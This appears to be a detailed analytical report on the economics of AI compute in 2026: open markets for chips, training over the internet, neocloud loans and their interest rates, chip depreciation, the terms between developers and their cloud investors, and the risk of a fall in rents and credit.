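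One of Fluence's larger lots, with 1,024 B200s, is still enough to train a large model. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, has been training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are active for any one token, on 18 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is to multiply active parameters by tokens and then by six, which gives about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. By Denain and Wu's method, that takes 2.8 million H100-hours, or about $6.6 million at $2.35 an hour. If a B200 does the work of two H100s, the Fluence lot could finish the training in about two months.

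Marin didn't get its chips from a market, however. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits a gift of compute from the foundation of Jensen Huang and his wife, Lori, and says the project's earlier models ran on chips donated by Google. Some European developers also get compute outside the market. Simpson's *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (2026) describes how to scale up training of a model with about a trillion parameters on shared public machines.

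### What newer developers can get

A frontier training run costs less than the research behind it. At $12 million per megawatt per year, renting the compute for Anthropic's largest initial training run (under 200 megawatts for about two months) would cost at most $400 million. That excludes the later stages of training, which are unlikely to bring the total close to the cost of research. If research took 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in the second quarter of 2026, as it did in 2025, it cost almost $3.4 billion in three months.

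Several developers founded by well-known researchers are trying to catch up. The table shows arrangements reported by FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

| Developer | Source of compute | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Google Cloud | Undisclosed |
| Thinking Machines | Nvidia partnership | At least 1 gigawatt planned |
| Reflection AI | Two contracts, the larger with SpaceX at $150 million a month | About 80 to 120 megawatts |
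| Discovery Loop | Google, which is also an investor | Undisclosed |

Reflection AI could do a training run as large as Anthropic's. With 80 to 120 megawatts, it would need three to five months to do what 200 megawatts can do in two. But during those months it would have almost no compute left for experiments or for serving customers, while Anthropic would have several gigawatts for both.

Safe Superintelligence raised $3 billion in two rounds between September 2024 and April 2025. That is slightly less than Anthropic spends on research compute in one quarter. Anthropic had $134 billion in cash when it published its share prospectus, according to Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks*.

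Thinking Machines has the most ambitious plan, but a gigawatt would cost about $12 billion a year at normal rental rates. FutureSearch estimates the company's other contracts at tens of megawatts to perhaps a few hundred, so how much the company can do depends on when the Nvidia systems arrive and who pays for them.

All four developers got their main supply of compute through private deals with a chip-maker, a cloud company or a rival. This weakens the argument that public prices would help newcomers by ending private favours, because newcomers with famous founders often receive those favours. An open market would do more for startups without such connections, but they are also less likely to have hundreds of millions of dollars to spend.

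Better methods may reduce the resources a newcomer needs. DoNews' *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026) reports that the startup Mirendil trained a base model for coding with one human researcher, who supervised AI agents for three and a half months. The model has between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters and, according to Mirendil, cost less than $10 million. In a test of how well models predict unfamiliar code, it did better than base models from DeepSeek and Z.ai but worse than Moonshot's Kimi K3. The result is impressive for the price, but the test covers only one skill, and the models it came close to are behind the frontier.

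### Training across separate sites

Distributed training could make small lots more useful by combining chips in different places. Companies already train models across several data centres, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 GPUs split between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart, and kept more than 96% of the speed it achieved at one site. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. These methods help companies that already control large data centres, because they can afford fast private links between them.

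Small buyers would need to train over the public internet. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way. Each participant trained a copy of the model for 20 minutes at a time, then shared only the most important changes, compressed by a factor of more than 146. Sharing took 70 seconds, so the chips spent about 94% of their time computing. The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, after training on about half as much text. It scored 67.1% on a general-knowledge test, against 65.6% for Llama 2, but did slightly worse on several other tests.

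Anyone with at least eight B200s could join the Covenant run. Renting eight at $5.30 an hour each would cost about $31,000 a month. An average of 17 participants contributed at any one time, or about 136 B200s at eight per participant. A single 1,024-chip lot from Fluence would have been more than seven times as large and much simpler to use.

Avraham and colleagues made it easier for machines to join a training run. Over 40 days, they trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 330 machines, most of them consumer GPUs connected over the internet. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. The system was 63% as efficient as ordinary training on H100s. But by the same rule of thumb and hourly rate as before, renting enough H100s for this run would have cost less than $70,000.

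This project may matter more for who controls a model than for what it costs to train. Each machine held only one part of the model, so no participant ever had all the parameters. The researchers present this as a route to models that contributors own collectively, since nobody could copy the finished model and leave. But their company, Pluralis, still hosted the services that saved the model's progress and monitored the run, and one central component decided which machines could join, so fewer people could stop the run than contributed to it.

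Training over the internet remains far behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than leading models such as Grok 4. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but at those rates they would still take five and a half years to catch up. The Covenant run used about 5 × 10^23 operations, within the range Epoch AI had already counted.

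Epoch AI thinks that training over the internet is technically feasible at frontier scale and that gathering enough chips is the harder problem. The largest volunteer network on record was Folding@home, in which people lent their computers to medical research. At its peak, it could have supplied about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough for a model of GPT-4's generation. Splitting training across sites also wastes compute. In one study that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and a simple extrapolation suggests a sixfold penalty at 10,000 sites. A network that had to rent its chips would therefore pay more for the same model than a company with one large cluster.

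### Which work an open market opens up

The lots of compute sold on open markets suit fine-tuning much better than frontier training. After the main Covenant run, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and instructions, just over 1% of what they had used to train it. Estimated the same way as before, this fine-tuning would take about 7,200 H100-hours and cost $17,000. A company can also fine-tune an open-weight model that someone else paid to train, as Anysphere did when it built its coding model on Moonshot's.

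Running models is even easier to distribute, because each request can go to a different server. In *We watched social media concentrate* (Liberman and Liberman, 2026), the founders of the compute network Gonka argue that an open network only has to make the hyperscalers "optional", not beat them. They designed Gonka for running models rather than training them. Such a network could limit what a cloud company charges for running an open-weight model, but it would give its users no say in what developers train next.

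Scattered chips may also suit reinforcement learning, a part of frontier training in which a model attempts many problems and learns from its successful attempts. Generating the attempts is a form of inference, so the machines doing it need to communicate much less with one another. The startup Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to train a model called INTELLECT-2, and the network that generated attempts used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model. However, Epoch AI notes that Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

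So far, open markets appear to widen access to fine-tuning, running models, and training models well behind the frontier. Only developers that can raise hundreds of millions of dollars for the training run and billions for the research can train frontier models, and they rent their clusters privately.

An open market could still matter to the frontier if it lets more people run experiments. Most research compute goes to experiments, and many of them fit on a few hundred chips, so a startup could use the market to show that a new method works on a small model. To try the method at full scale, the startup would have to raise money for a private lease and bid against Anthropic and OpenAI. If it had published the method, those companies could use it too.

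## How the build-out is financed and what rights financiers gain

A startup that wants a private lease has to persuade investors to pay for compute long before it earns anything. Larger companies have the same problem on a larger scale. They fund chips and data centres from profits, loans, bonds, leasing companies or their own suppliers. The source of funding determines who bears the loss if AI earns less than expected, and sometimes gives financiers a say in what a developer does.

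### Where the money comes from

The simplest way to finance the build-out is to spend profits. Meta planned to invest up to $65 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the AI Now Institute. It pays chip-makers and builders from its advertising revenue, so no lender could step in if the investment lost money. Shareholders would bear the loss, but Mark Zuckerberg controls most of their votes. Even very profitable companies now want outside money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its build-out.

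Neoclouds don't have profits on that scale, so they borrow against their chips and their customers' contracts. In March 2026, CoreWeave announced an $8.5 billion loan of this kind, backed by contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). The lenders pay out the loan in stages, CoreWeave installs the chips, and Meta pays to use them. The lenders collect what they are owed before CoreWeave gets the rest.

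The loan is non-recourse, so if Meta's payments stopped, the lenders could take the chips and the contract but, with some exceptions, not CoreWeave's other property. CoreWeave would lose its own stake first, and the lenders would bear any loss beyond that. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *CoreWeave* that the company's customers owe money only if it delivers, so the lenders also depend on its performance.

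A leasing company can buy the equipment instead and rent it to a developer. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes one that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, which it repays from Anthropic's rent. Broadcom, which works with Google on the chips, guarantees $29 billion of that debt. If the rent stopped, Broadcom could owe the lenders up to $29 billion, and they would depend on the chips alone to recover only the other $6 billion. An owner can normally take back leased equipment when a tenant defaults, but Google's chips would suit fewer new tenants than Nvidia's.

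The company that owns a data centre often doesn't own the chips inside it. The same survey of Anthropic's commitments includes a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus owned by the data-centre company TeraWulf. The tenant will probably replace its chips several times before the lease ends, so the landlord worries more about the tenant going out of business than about the chips becoming outdated.

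Landlords can also sell bonds and use the rent to pay the bondholders. Applied Digital, which builds data centres and leases them out, sold notes due in 2030 that pay 9.25% a year. Buyers paid $97 for each $100 of notes, so they earn about 10% a year if Applied Digital pays in full. If the rent falls short, its shareholders lose first, then the bondholders, who have a claim on the property but usually have to act together through a trustee. Hut 8, another data-centre company, sold notes that depend on a single project, whose cash it keeps separate from its other business. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) infers from market data that the yearly risk of default is about 0.3% for the Hut 8 notes and 13% for Applied Digital. A bond can also pool the rent from many leases, with investors in the riskiest slice taking the first losses.

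Suppliers also invest in their customers. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a November 2025 deal in which Microsoft offered to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Some of Microsoft's investment can return to it as cloud revenue, and Microsoft can spend some of that revenue on Nvidia's chips. If Anthropic failed, both companies would lose their investment and a large customer at the same time.

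Critics call such deals circular because they make demand look more independent of the suppliers than it is. Here, the suppliers' money could cover up to half of the commitment. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that when Anthropic filed its share prospectus, it had spent little of the $141 billion it had raised. Customers must have covered most of its costs so far.

Broadcom lends to Anthropic more directly. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent on equipment, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic pays no cash at first, but the notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. After three years, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.31 billion. Notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement carry 13% interest, which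 would bring that total to about $1.47 billion.

### A loan on 2,500 chips

Lenders charge very different interest rates on loans for similar hardware. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that the rate depends mainly on which company stands behind the equipment. The table adds the fixed rate on CoreWeave's March loan (Converge Digest) and the rate on a loan to the neocloud Lambda (*How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt*, Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

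| Financing | What lenders mainly rely on | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, $8.5 billion loan | Meta's contracts | About 5.9% |
| Lambda, $1 billion loan | Contracts with two investment-grade customers | 6.78% |
| SpaceX, chip lease of up to $51.3 billion | SpaceX's own credit | 8.28% |
| Fermi, equipment loans | Turbines and other equipment | 12.3% to 16.9% |

Suppose a neocloud with no famous customer buys 2,500 chips for $100 million. It puts in $20 million and borrows the rest. These inputs are illustrative:

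- Loan: $80 million over five years at 10%
- Yearly payment: $80 million × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10^−5) = $21.1 million
- Hours rented: 2,500 chips × 8,760 hours × 85% use = 18.6 million a year
- Running costs: $12 million a year

| Rent per GPU-hour | Yearly rent | Left after running costs | Times it covers the debt payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.35 | $43.7 million | $31.7 million | 1.50 |
| $1.78 | $33.1 million | $21.1 million | 1.00 |
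| $1.70 | $31.6 million | $19.6 million | 0.93 |

The highest and lowest rents, $2.35 and $1.70, are the one-year H100 rates that Nvidia reported for March 2026 and October 2025. At the highest rent, the neocloud keeps $10.6 million a year on its $20 million stake. A 24% fall from that rent would eliminate this margin, and at the lowest rent the neocloud would need another $1.5 million a year to pay its lenders.

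Lenders usually want to act before that happens. If this loan required income of at least 1.25 times the payment, the neocloud would break the condition once rent fell below $2.06. A common remedy is a cash trap, which keeps the money in an account the lenders control instead of releasing it to the owner. One of CoreWeave's loans has a cash trap that names OpenAI, so trouble at OpenAI, a customer, could cut off CoreWeave's cash.

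Compute futures could make such loans cheaper, as Brett Harrison of Architect told Transformer. If they lowered the rate in this example from 10% to 8%, the neocloud would save about $1.1 million a year, or six cents per GPU-hour, which would help the business but not transform it.

A lender that felt safer might also lend more. If it advanced 90% of the cost instead of 80%, the same $20 million would buy 5,000 chips instead of 2,500, but each chip would carry more debt, raising the break-even rent from $1.78 to $1.92. A compute market could therefore speed up construction most by encouraging heavier borrowing, which would leave neoclouds less able to survive a fall in rents.

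### How long a chip keeps earning

Residual value is what a chip or data centre can still earn or be sold for when a contract or loan ends. It matters most when the loan lasts longer than the customer's contract. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes such a loan, made in August 2026 for $2.6 billion. The customers can leave after about three years, but CoreWeave has to keep making loan payments for about two more.

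In the example, the neocloud would still owe $36.6 million after three years. If its customers left, it would have to sell the chips for at least that much or rent them out again for about $1.78 an hour. Nobody knows which old chips will be worth that much three years from now.

AI chips may have a short useful life because newer ones use electricity more efficiently. The defaultable-commodity framework assumes that each new generation does two to three times as much work per watt and that generations arrive almost yearly, which would make older chips uneconomic for frontier work within 18 to 36 months. Chips may remain useful for longer because owners can move them from training to inference, where customers care less about having the newest hardware. CoreWeave set the term of a $3.1 billion loan at about five and a half years, partly to match the useful life of its chips. Its latest loan,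 $4.3 billion for equipment that Meta will use, runs for six years, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026).

A chip can be too slow for a frontier training run and still earn more than its electricity costs, so both sides can be right about how long it stays useful. For a lender, the chip's useful life ends when its rental income no longer covers the debt payments.

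Past rents don't settle the dispute. The hourly rent for Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, fell 46% from about $3.00 in early 2023 to $1.62 in early 2026. If rents in the example fell that much in three years, they would cover only 55% of each remaining payment. But H100 rents rose in early 2026, more than three years after the chip first shipped, because compute was scarce. New supply can have the opposite effect, making old chips lose value faster than they would from age alone.

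The choice of useful life also changes reported profit. At a rent of $2.35, if the neocloud spreads the $100 million cost over six years, it records $16.7 million of depreciation a year and a profit of $15.1 million before interest. If it spreads the cost over three years, it records $33.3 million of depreciation a year and a loss of $1.6 million. The neocloud receives the same cash in both cases, so a lender that looks only at reported profit could misjudge the loan.

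### Pricing capacity from a seller that may default

A customer that pays in advance for next year's compute takes two risks. The compute may be worth less by then, and the seller may have gone bankrupt. The defaultable-commodity framework combines them in one price. In simplified form:

price today = chance the seller survives × value of the compute at delivery + expected recovery after a default − expected losses from outages

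The paper applies this to an hour on an H100, priced in late 2024 for delivery two years later. The chip then rented for $2.58 an hour.

1. The model gives the chip an 84% chance of still being in mid-life at delivery, worth $1.57 an hour, and a 16% chance of having become an older commodity chip, worth $1.04. The average is about $1.49.
2. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds paid 4.54 percentage points more than safe debt. If creditors recover 35% after a default, that implies a default rate of about 7% a year and an 87% chance that CoreWeave survives for two years.
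3. Multiplying $1.49 by the chance of survival gives about $1.30. Expected recovery adds $0.12, and expected outages subtract $0.04.
4. The resulting price is about $1.37.

The chip's ageing accounts for $1.09 of the $1.21 difference from the original rent, and the risk that CoreWeave fails accounts for the other $0.12. Buyers should therefore care more about what the compute will be worth than about who sells it, at least while the seller is reasonably sound financially.

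The method did well in a test on the A100. From the price in early 2023, it predicted $1.53 for early 2026, close to the actual $1.62. A steady 25% yearly decline would have given $1.42. But its H100 forecast looks too low, since rents stopped falling and rose in early 2026. The model deliberately leaves out changes in demand, which a lender can't ignore. The paper also attributes much of the H100's earlier decline to oversupply, so the close match between that decline and the model's ageing rate is weak evidence that the rate is right.

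The framework's comparison between sellers is less convincing. It prices Applied Digital's compute at $1.43, above CoreWeave's $1.37, although Applied Digital is more likely to default. The calculation assumes that Applied Digital's customers would recover 55% in a default, as its secured bondholders expect to. A customer that has paid in advance wouldn't normally share the bondholders' claim on the property and would probably recover much less. With a 35% recovery, the price falls to about $1.32, below CoreWeave's.

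### What financiers can ask of a developer

Lenders to a neocloud have rights over the neocloud, but few or none over the developers that rent from it. They can hold back its cash or take its chips, but they can't tell a developer such as OpenAI what to train. They influence AI development mainly by deciding whose contracts are good enough to lend against. One CoreWeave loan advances 90% against one class of contract, reportedly those with Microsoft, and 75% against another, reportedly those with OpenAI. If these percentages apply to the cost of the chips, CoreWeave has to raise $10 million elsewhere for every $100 million of chips that Microsoft will use, and $25 million for every $100 million that OpenAI will use. It would probably have to raise even more for chips used by a startup with no credit rating.

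A customer can make up for weak credit by paying early. CoreWeave told investors in November that customers had prepaid on 70% of its deals in 2026, according to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

Investors in a developer can also ask for spending commitments, exclusive rights and a share of revenue. In 2025, the AI Now Institute argued that cloud companies used these terms to keep developers dependent on them, and its main example was Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. The two companies changed their terms in April 2026, and Microsoft (2026) published a summary of the new agreement. Quartz (2026) reports a revenue share of 20%, and Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* puts Microsoft's stake after OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring at 27%.

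| Right | Before April 2026 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling OpenAI's models | Microsoft had exclusive cloud rights | OpenAI can sell through any cloud, but its products normally launch first on Microsoft's |
| Using OpenAI's technology | Exclusive licence | Non-exclusive licence until 2032 |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | 20%, with no overall limit | 20% until 2030, up to a cap |
| Effect of reaching AGI on payments | Could change what the companies owed | None |
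| Ownership | About 27% | Microsoft remains a major shareholder |

Microsoft gave up the right that most restricted OpenAI's choice of cloud, but kept its access to OpenAI's technology and its share of the revenue. The payments due no longer depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI. This removes an incentive to dispute the definition of AGI, a dispute that could have been worth billions of dollars.

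The revenue share still affects who gets compute. If a megawatt earns OpenAI $50 million a year, $10 million goes to Microsoft, so OpenAI can offer at most $40 million a year for the next one. A rival that earned the same but owed no revenue share could outbid it. At its current revenue of about $50 billion a year, OpenAI would pay Microsoft about $10 billion a year. Particle News puts the cap on total payments at $38 billion. If that figure is right and counts only payments under the new terms, OpenAI would reach it in just under four years, or sooner if revenue grows.

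Anthropic's cloud investors have less formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says its business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. After the public offering, a company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust will generally choose a majority of the board. Amazon can own up to 12% of Anthropic and Google up to 14.99%, though each can waive its own limit. A larger stake would give either investor more of the profit, but no votes while it holds the non-voting class of shares.

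Investors have more influence through future funding. Zinner reports that Google has offered up to $20 billion more, subject to revenue targets and conditions in certain compute contracts. Google can delay the money tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps that depend on compute-capacity milestones. These terms don't let either investor choose what Anthropic trains, but they do reward it for growing. A developer that chose to expand more slowly could lose some of its funding.

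Amazon also has a stronger position than an ordinary lender, which would have to wait for Anthropic to pay. Anthropic owes Amazon $6.2 billion on older loans, and when they fall due, Amazon can recover money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under other contracts.

The supply contracts may restrict Anthropic more than the shares do. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft would average about $36 billion a year if spread evenly over the remaining term. If Anthropic stopped using their computers for three months, it could still owe about $9 billion for that period. Pausing only training would cost less, because Anthropic could still use the chips to serve customers. Sean adds that the money becomes due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

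None of these three clouds has exclusive use of Anthropic's models. SpaceX has kept more control over its chips than the clouds have over theirs, because it can cancel its two agreements on 90 days' notice once their initial fixed periods end in January and March 2027. However, the deal is worth about $3.1 billion a month to SpaceX at full capacity, which gives it a good reason not to cancel.

### OpenAI's revenue and its commitments

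OpenAI had about $50 billion in annualised revenue at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI has signed compute contracts worth $730.4 billion, which is more than 14 years of revenue at that rate. About $300 billion of that is with Oracle.

The comparison is useful but a little unfair, because the contracts run for years and some amounts are upper limits. Paying the full sum evenly over six years would cost OpenAI about $122 billion a year. If compute took half of its revenue, OpenAI would need to bring in about $243 billion a year, almost five times what it earns now. The six-year schedule and the 50% share are assumptions, but even a much longer schedule would require OpenAI to grow a lot.

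OpenAI has grown that fast before. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. If annualised revenue tripled again, to $150 billion, it would exceed the yearly payment in the example but leave little for staff, Microsoft's share or anything else. However, results for the current quarter have been nearly 20% below OpenAI's own projections. Two flat months matter to a company that has committed this much in advance, even though they don't prove that growth has ended.

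OpenAI also spends far more than it earns. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), which works out to about $2.09 of adjusted costs for each dollar of revenue. Until the gap closes, OpenAI has to pay part of its compute bill with investors' money.

Anthropic has a similar mismatch, but more cash. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases. As of June, its customers had committed to pay it only about $10.8 billion, roughly $1 for every $44 that Anthropic has promised its suppliers. Most customers pay for what they use and can leave at short notice. Anthropic is trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would make its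 income more like its cloud commitments.

Nobody outside OpenAI and its suppliers knows how much of its commitment OpenAI could cancel. AIStockWire found no public cancellation terms for $688 billion of the contracts. Oracle is building for OpenAI anyway, and said in November that it had secured all the funding for its current investment cycle, including money from its own suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). If OpenAI paid less than it promised, Oracle would still owe its lenders and would have to find other customers for a large amount of compute.

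OpenAI's need for cash could give its financiers more power than their current contracts do. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off a public listing until at least 2027. While investors compete to buy its shares, it can refuse terms that would limit its choices. If OpenAI had to raise money after several quarters without growth, a cloud company could ask for exclusive selling rights again, and a lender could ask for first claim on OpenAI's revenue.

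## What happens if the price of compute falls

Rents for two of Nvidia's newest chips, the B300 and the GB300, fell by 10% in November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), this was the first monthly fall SemiAnalysis had recorded for most types of contract. Rents had risen so steeply earlier in the year that most owners could probably absorb the drop. A larger fall would test the loans, leases and guarantees behind the build-out, and could move a lot of compute to new owners.

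### From lower rents to cancelled projects

Rama Cont, a professor of mathematical finance at Oxford, told Transformer that a successor to DeepSeek's efficient model of January 2025, or software that puts idle chips to work, might cause prices to fall. A better chip would also lower the rent on older ones. Prices could also fall if customers spend less than expected or too many data centres open at once.

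Who loses money depends on why the price falls. A better chip hurts owners of the previous generation, while weak demand hurts every owner. The effect of a more efficient model is harder to predict. If it does the same work in a third of the chip time, customers would have to use three times as many tokens to keep the same chips busy, which they may well do. The economist William Stanley Jevons found in the nineteenth century that England burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient.

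Tenants may be unable to pay for chips even when the chips are busy. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that AI use surged in 2026, but token prices fell so fast that growth in spending slowed sharply. An economist at the payments company Ramp told Phillips that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most.

When rents fall, some owners lose income sooner than others. An owner that rents by the month loses income at once. An owner whose leases end before its loans do loses income when the leases end, while it still has debt to repay. An owner with a five-year take-or-pay contract keeps collecting the old rent during the contract for as long as the customer can pay. For the neocloud in the earlier loan example, a 24% fall in rent was enough to eliminate its margin.

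If the neocloud misses its payments, the lender can take the chips, but by then they are worth less too. Their value falls faster than the rent because running costs stay the same. Suppose a chip earns $20,000 a year in rent, costs $5,000 a year to run and has four years of use left. Ignoring interest:

| Situation | Income after running costs | Years left | Most a buyer should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
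| Before the fall | $15,000 a year | 4 | $60,000 |
| Rent falls 30% | $9,000 a year | 4 | $36,000 |
| Rent falls 30% because a better chip arrives | $9,000 a year | 3 | $27,000 |

A $40,000 loan against this chip would have seemed safe before the price fell. Afterwards, the lender would lose at least $4,000, or $13,000 if a better chip had also shortened the old one's life.

A chip stays on the market after its owner defaults on the loan. Someone who buys it from the lender for $27,000 has less to earn back than the first owner did, so can charge less. Even an owner who can't recover the purchase price will keep the chip running while it earns more than $5,000 a year. Rents could therefore fall by 75% before anyone had a reason to switch the chip off, and owners still repaying their loans would have to compete at those rents.

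Lenders would then lend less against new chips. A neocloud with $20 million of its own can buy $100 million of chips if lenders cover 80% of the cost, but only $50 million if they cover 60%. Neoclouds would cancel chip orders and data centres, so chip-makers and builders would lose sales. Suppliers that had invested in their customers would also lose money on those investments. The cancellations would eventually reduce the glut, but data centres already under construction would keep adding chips in the meantime.

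### The central banks' warning

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warns of a similar sequence in *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of its annual report. Disappointing returns could cause "a sudden pullback in financing", the chapter says, and turn the boom into "a protracted investment bust". The five largest hyperscalers were on course to spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2025 and 2026, faster than their earnings could cover.

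The BIS thinks these companies may be overspending because each expects only a few winners. In the simplest model of such a contest, a company's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending, and each company does best by spending:

spending per company = value of the prize × (number of companies − 1) ÷ (number of companies)²

If five companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, each spends $16 billion, or $80 billion in total. If the market turns out to be worth only $50 billion, they lose $30 billion between them. Two companies would have spent $50 billion in total and broken even. The BIS's own model adds debt and companies' investments in one another. In its pessimistic scenario, where AI is half as productive as expected and some financing disappears, the industry as a whole can lose money.

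Shortages can make the overspending worse, because companies respond by signing long contracts for future capacity. Hyperscalers also lease data centres from other companies on long contracts with exit clauses, and few of the terms are public. The BIS mentions the risk that owners have pledged the same asset more than once. If two lenders accepted the same chips as collateral, selling the chips might raise only enough to repay one of them.

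Losses on AI could also hurt borrowers with no connection to it. Direct lending funds, which make loans outside the banking system, have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. Many small and medium-sized companies borrow from these funds. If the funds lost money on AI, they might stop lending to companies outside AI, such as machine-tool makers.

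The BIS compares the AI boom with the canal, railway, electrification and dotcom booms, each of which ended in a fall in investment and a recession. Because the BIS picked booms that ended badly, the comparison can't be used to estimate how likely a bust is, but it does show that investors can lose heavily on a technology that works.

### Shares, credit and rents in autumn 2026

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index reached a record on 6 October 2026. By 20 November it had fallen 18%, and Nvidia's market value was about $2.7 trillion below its October peak, according to *AI Stock Crash* (Petrov, 2026). The worst day was 5 November, when the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% and investors lost more than $3 trillion, according to *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (凤凰网, 2026). Stocks recovered part of the loss later that month.

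The fall on 5 November came after the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Many of their candidates had promised to restrict data centres, and Goldman Sachs estimated that local bans could affect about 45% of planned American capacity. Such bans would hurt builders and chip-makers, but owners of existing data centres would face fewer competitors. So the fall is poor evidence that investors expected a glut of compute.

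Other explanations were mainly financial. Phillips points to rising borrowing costs and to the gap between chip rents, which had risen that year, and token prices, which had fallen. By late November, investors were also worried about a surplus of chips.

CoreWeave's bonds fell along with its shares. Phillips and Peck (2026) report in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* that on 14 October the shares fell about 15.5% and the yield on the company's bonds rose above 15%. They found no clear cause, though high inflation figures had pushed up interest rates that morning. On 24 November, the shares fell almost 12% and another CoreWeave bond yielded more than 17%, according to 金融界's *AI信贷担忧升温，CoreWeave股价跌近12%* (2026).

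The annual cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years rose above 12% of the insured amount. If creditors would recover 35% after a default, that implies a default rate of about 18% a year, compared with the 7% that bond prices implied in late 2024. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking on the risk, beyond the losses they expect. Insuring Oracle's debt cost about 3.6% a year.

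The strongest companies could still borrow. In the week before the election results, the five hyperscalers sold $67 billion of bonds, bringing their total for the year to $296 billion. They needed the money because together they had invested more in the third quarter than their businesses generated in cash. In early November, AI borrowers had to offer about 0.18 percentage points of extra yield to sell new bonds, compared with less than 0.07 for other companies. Some of the pressure on credit therefore came from the amount of debt on sale.

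Banks became more cautious too. The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report, describes tighter terms even on loans guaranteed by hyperscalers, and neoclouds shelving bond sales. Banks were also selling debt tied to data centres and chips, according to Techkoll's *Banker säljer skulder kopplade till datacenter och AI-chip* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. Lenders began to pull back before rents had fallen far, so the chain can start with credit as well as rents.

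Chip rents started falling later than share prices. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that by late November, Ornn's index for the B300 had fallen 24% from its mid-October level. Ornn's H200 index had fallen 16% since early November, and its B200 index about 9%. SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12.

Those rents were still high. B200 rents remained 48% above their late-August level, and the market rate for an H200, an H100 with more memory, was $6.53 an hour. In March, Nvidia had put the rate for an H100 at $2.35 an hour. The chips and contracts differ, but the gap suggests that, for most lenders, rents could still fall a long way before they no longer covered the debt on older chips.

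SemiAnalysis attributes November's fall in prices to new supply. For most of 2026, almost all new chips went to customers with five-year contracts, so few shorter leases were traded and their prices became distorted. Then an Nvidia programme began adding more than 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for leases of one to three years. SpaceX was building another 3 gigawatts, and new American export rules left about 300 megawatts without their foreign tenants. Part of the fall may therefore be a correction, since prices had risen too high when few leases were traded.

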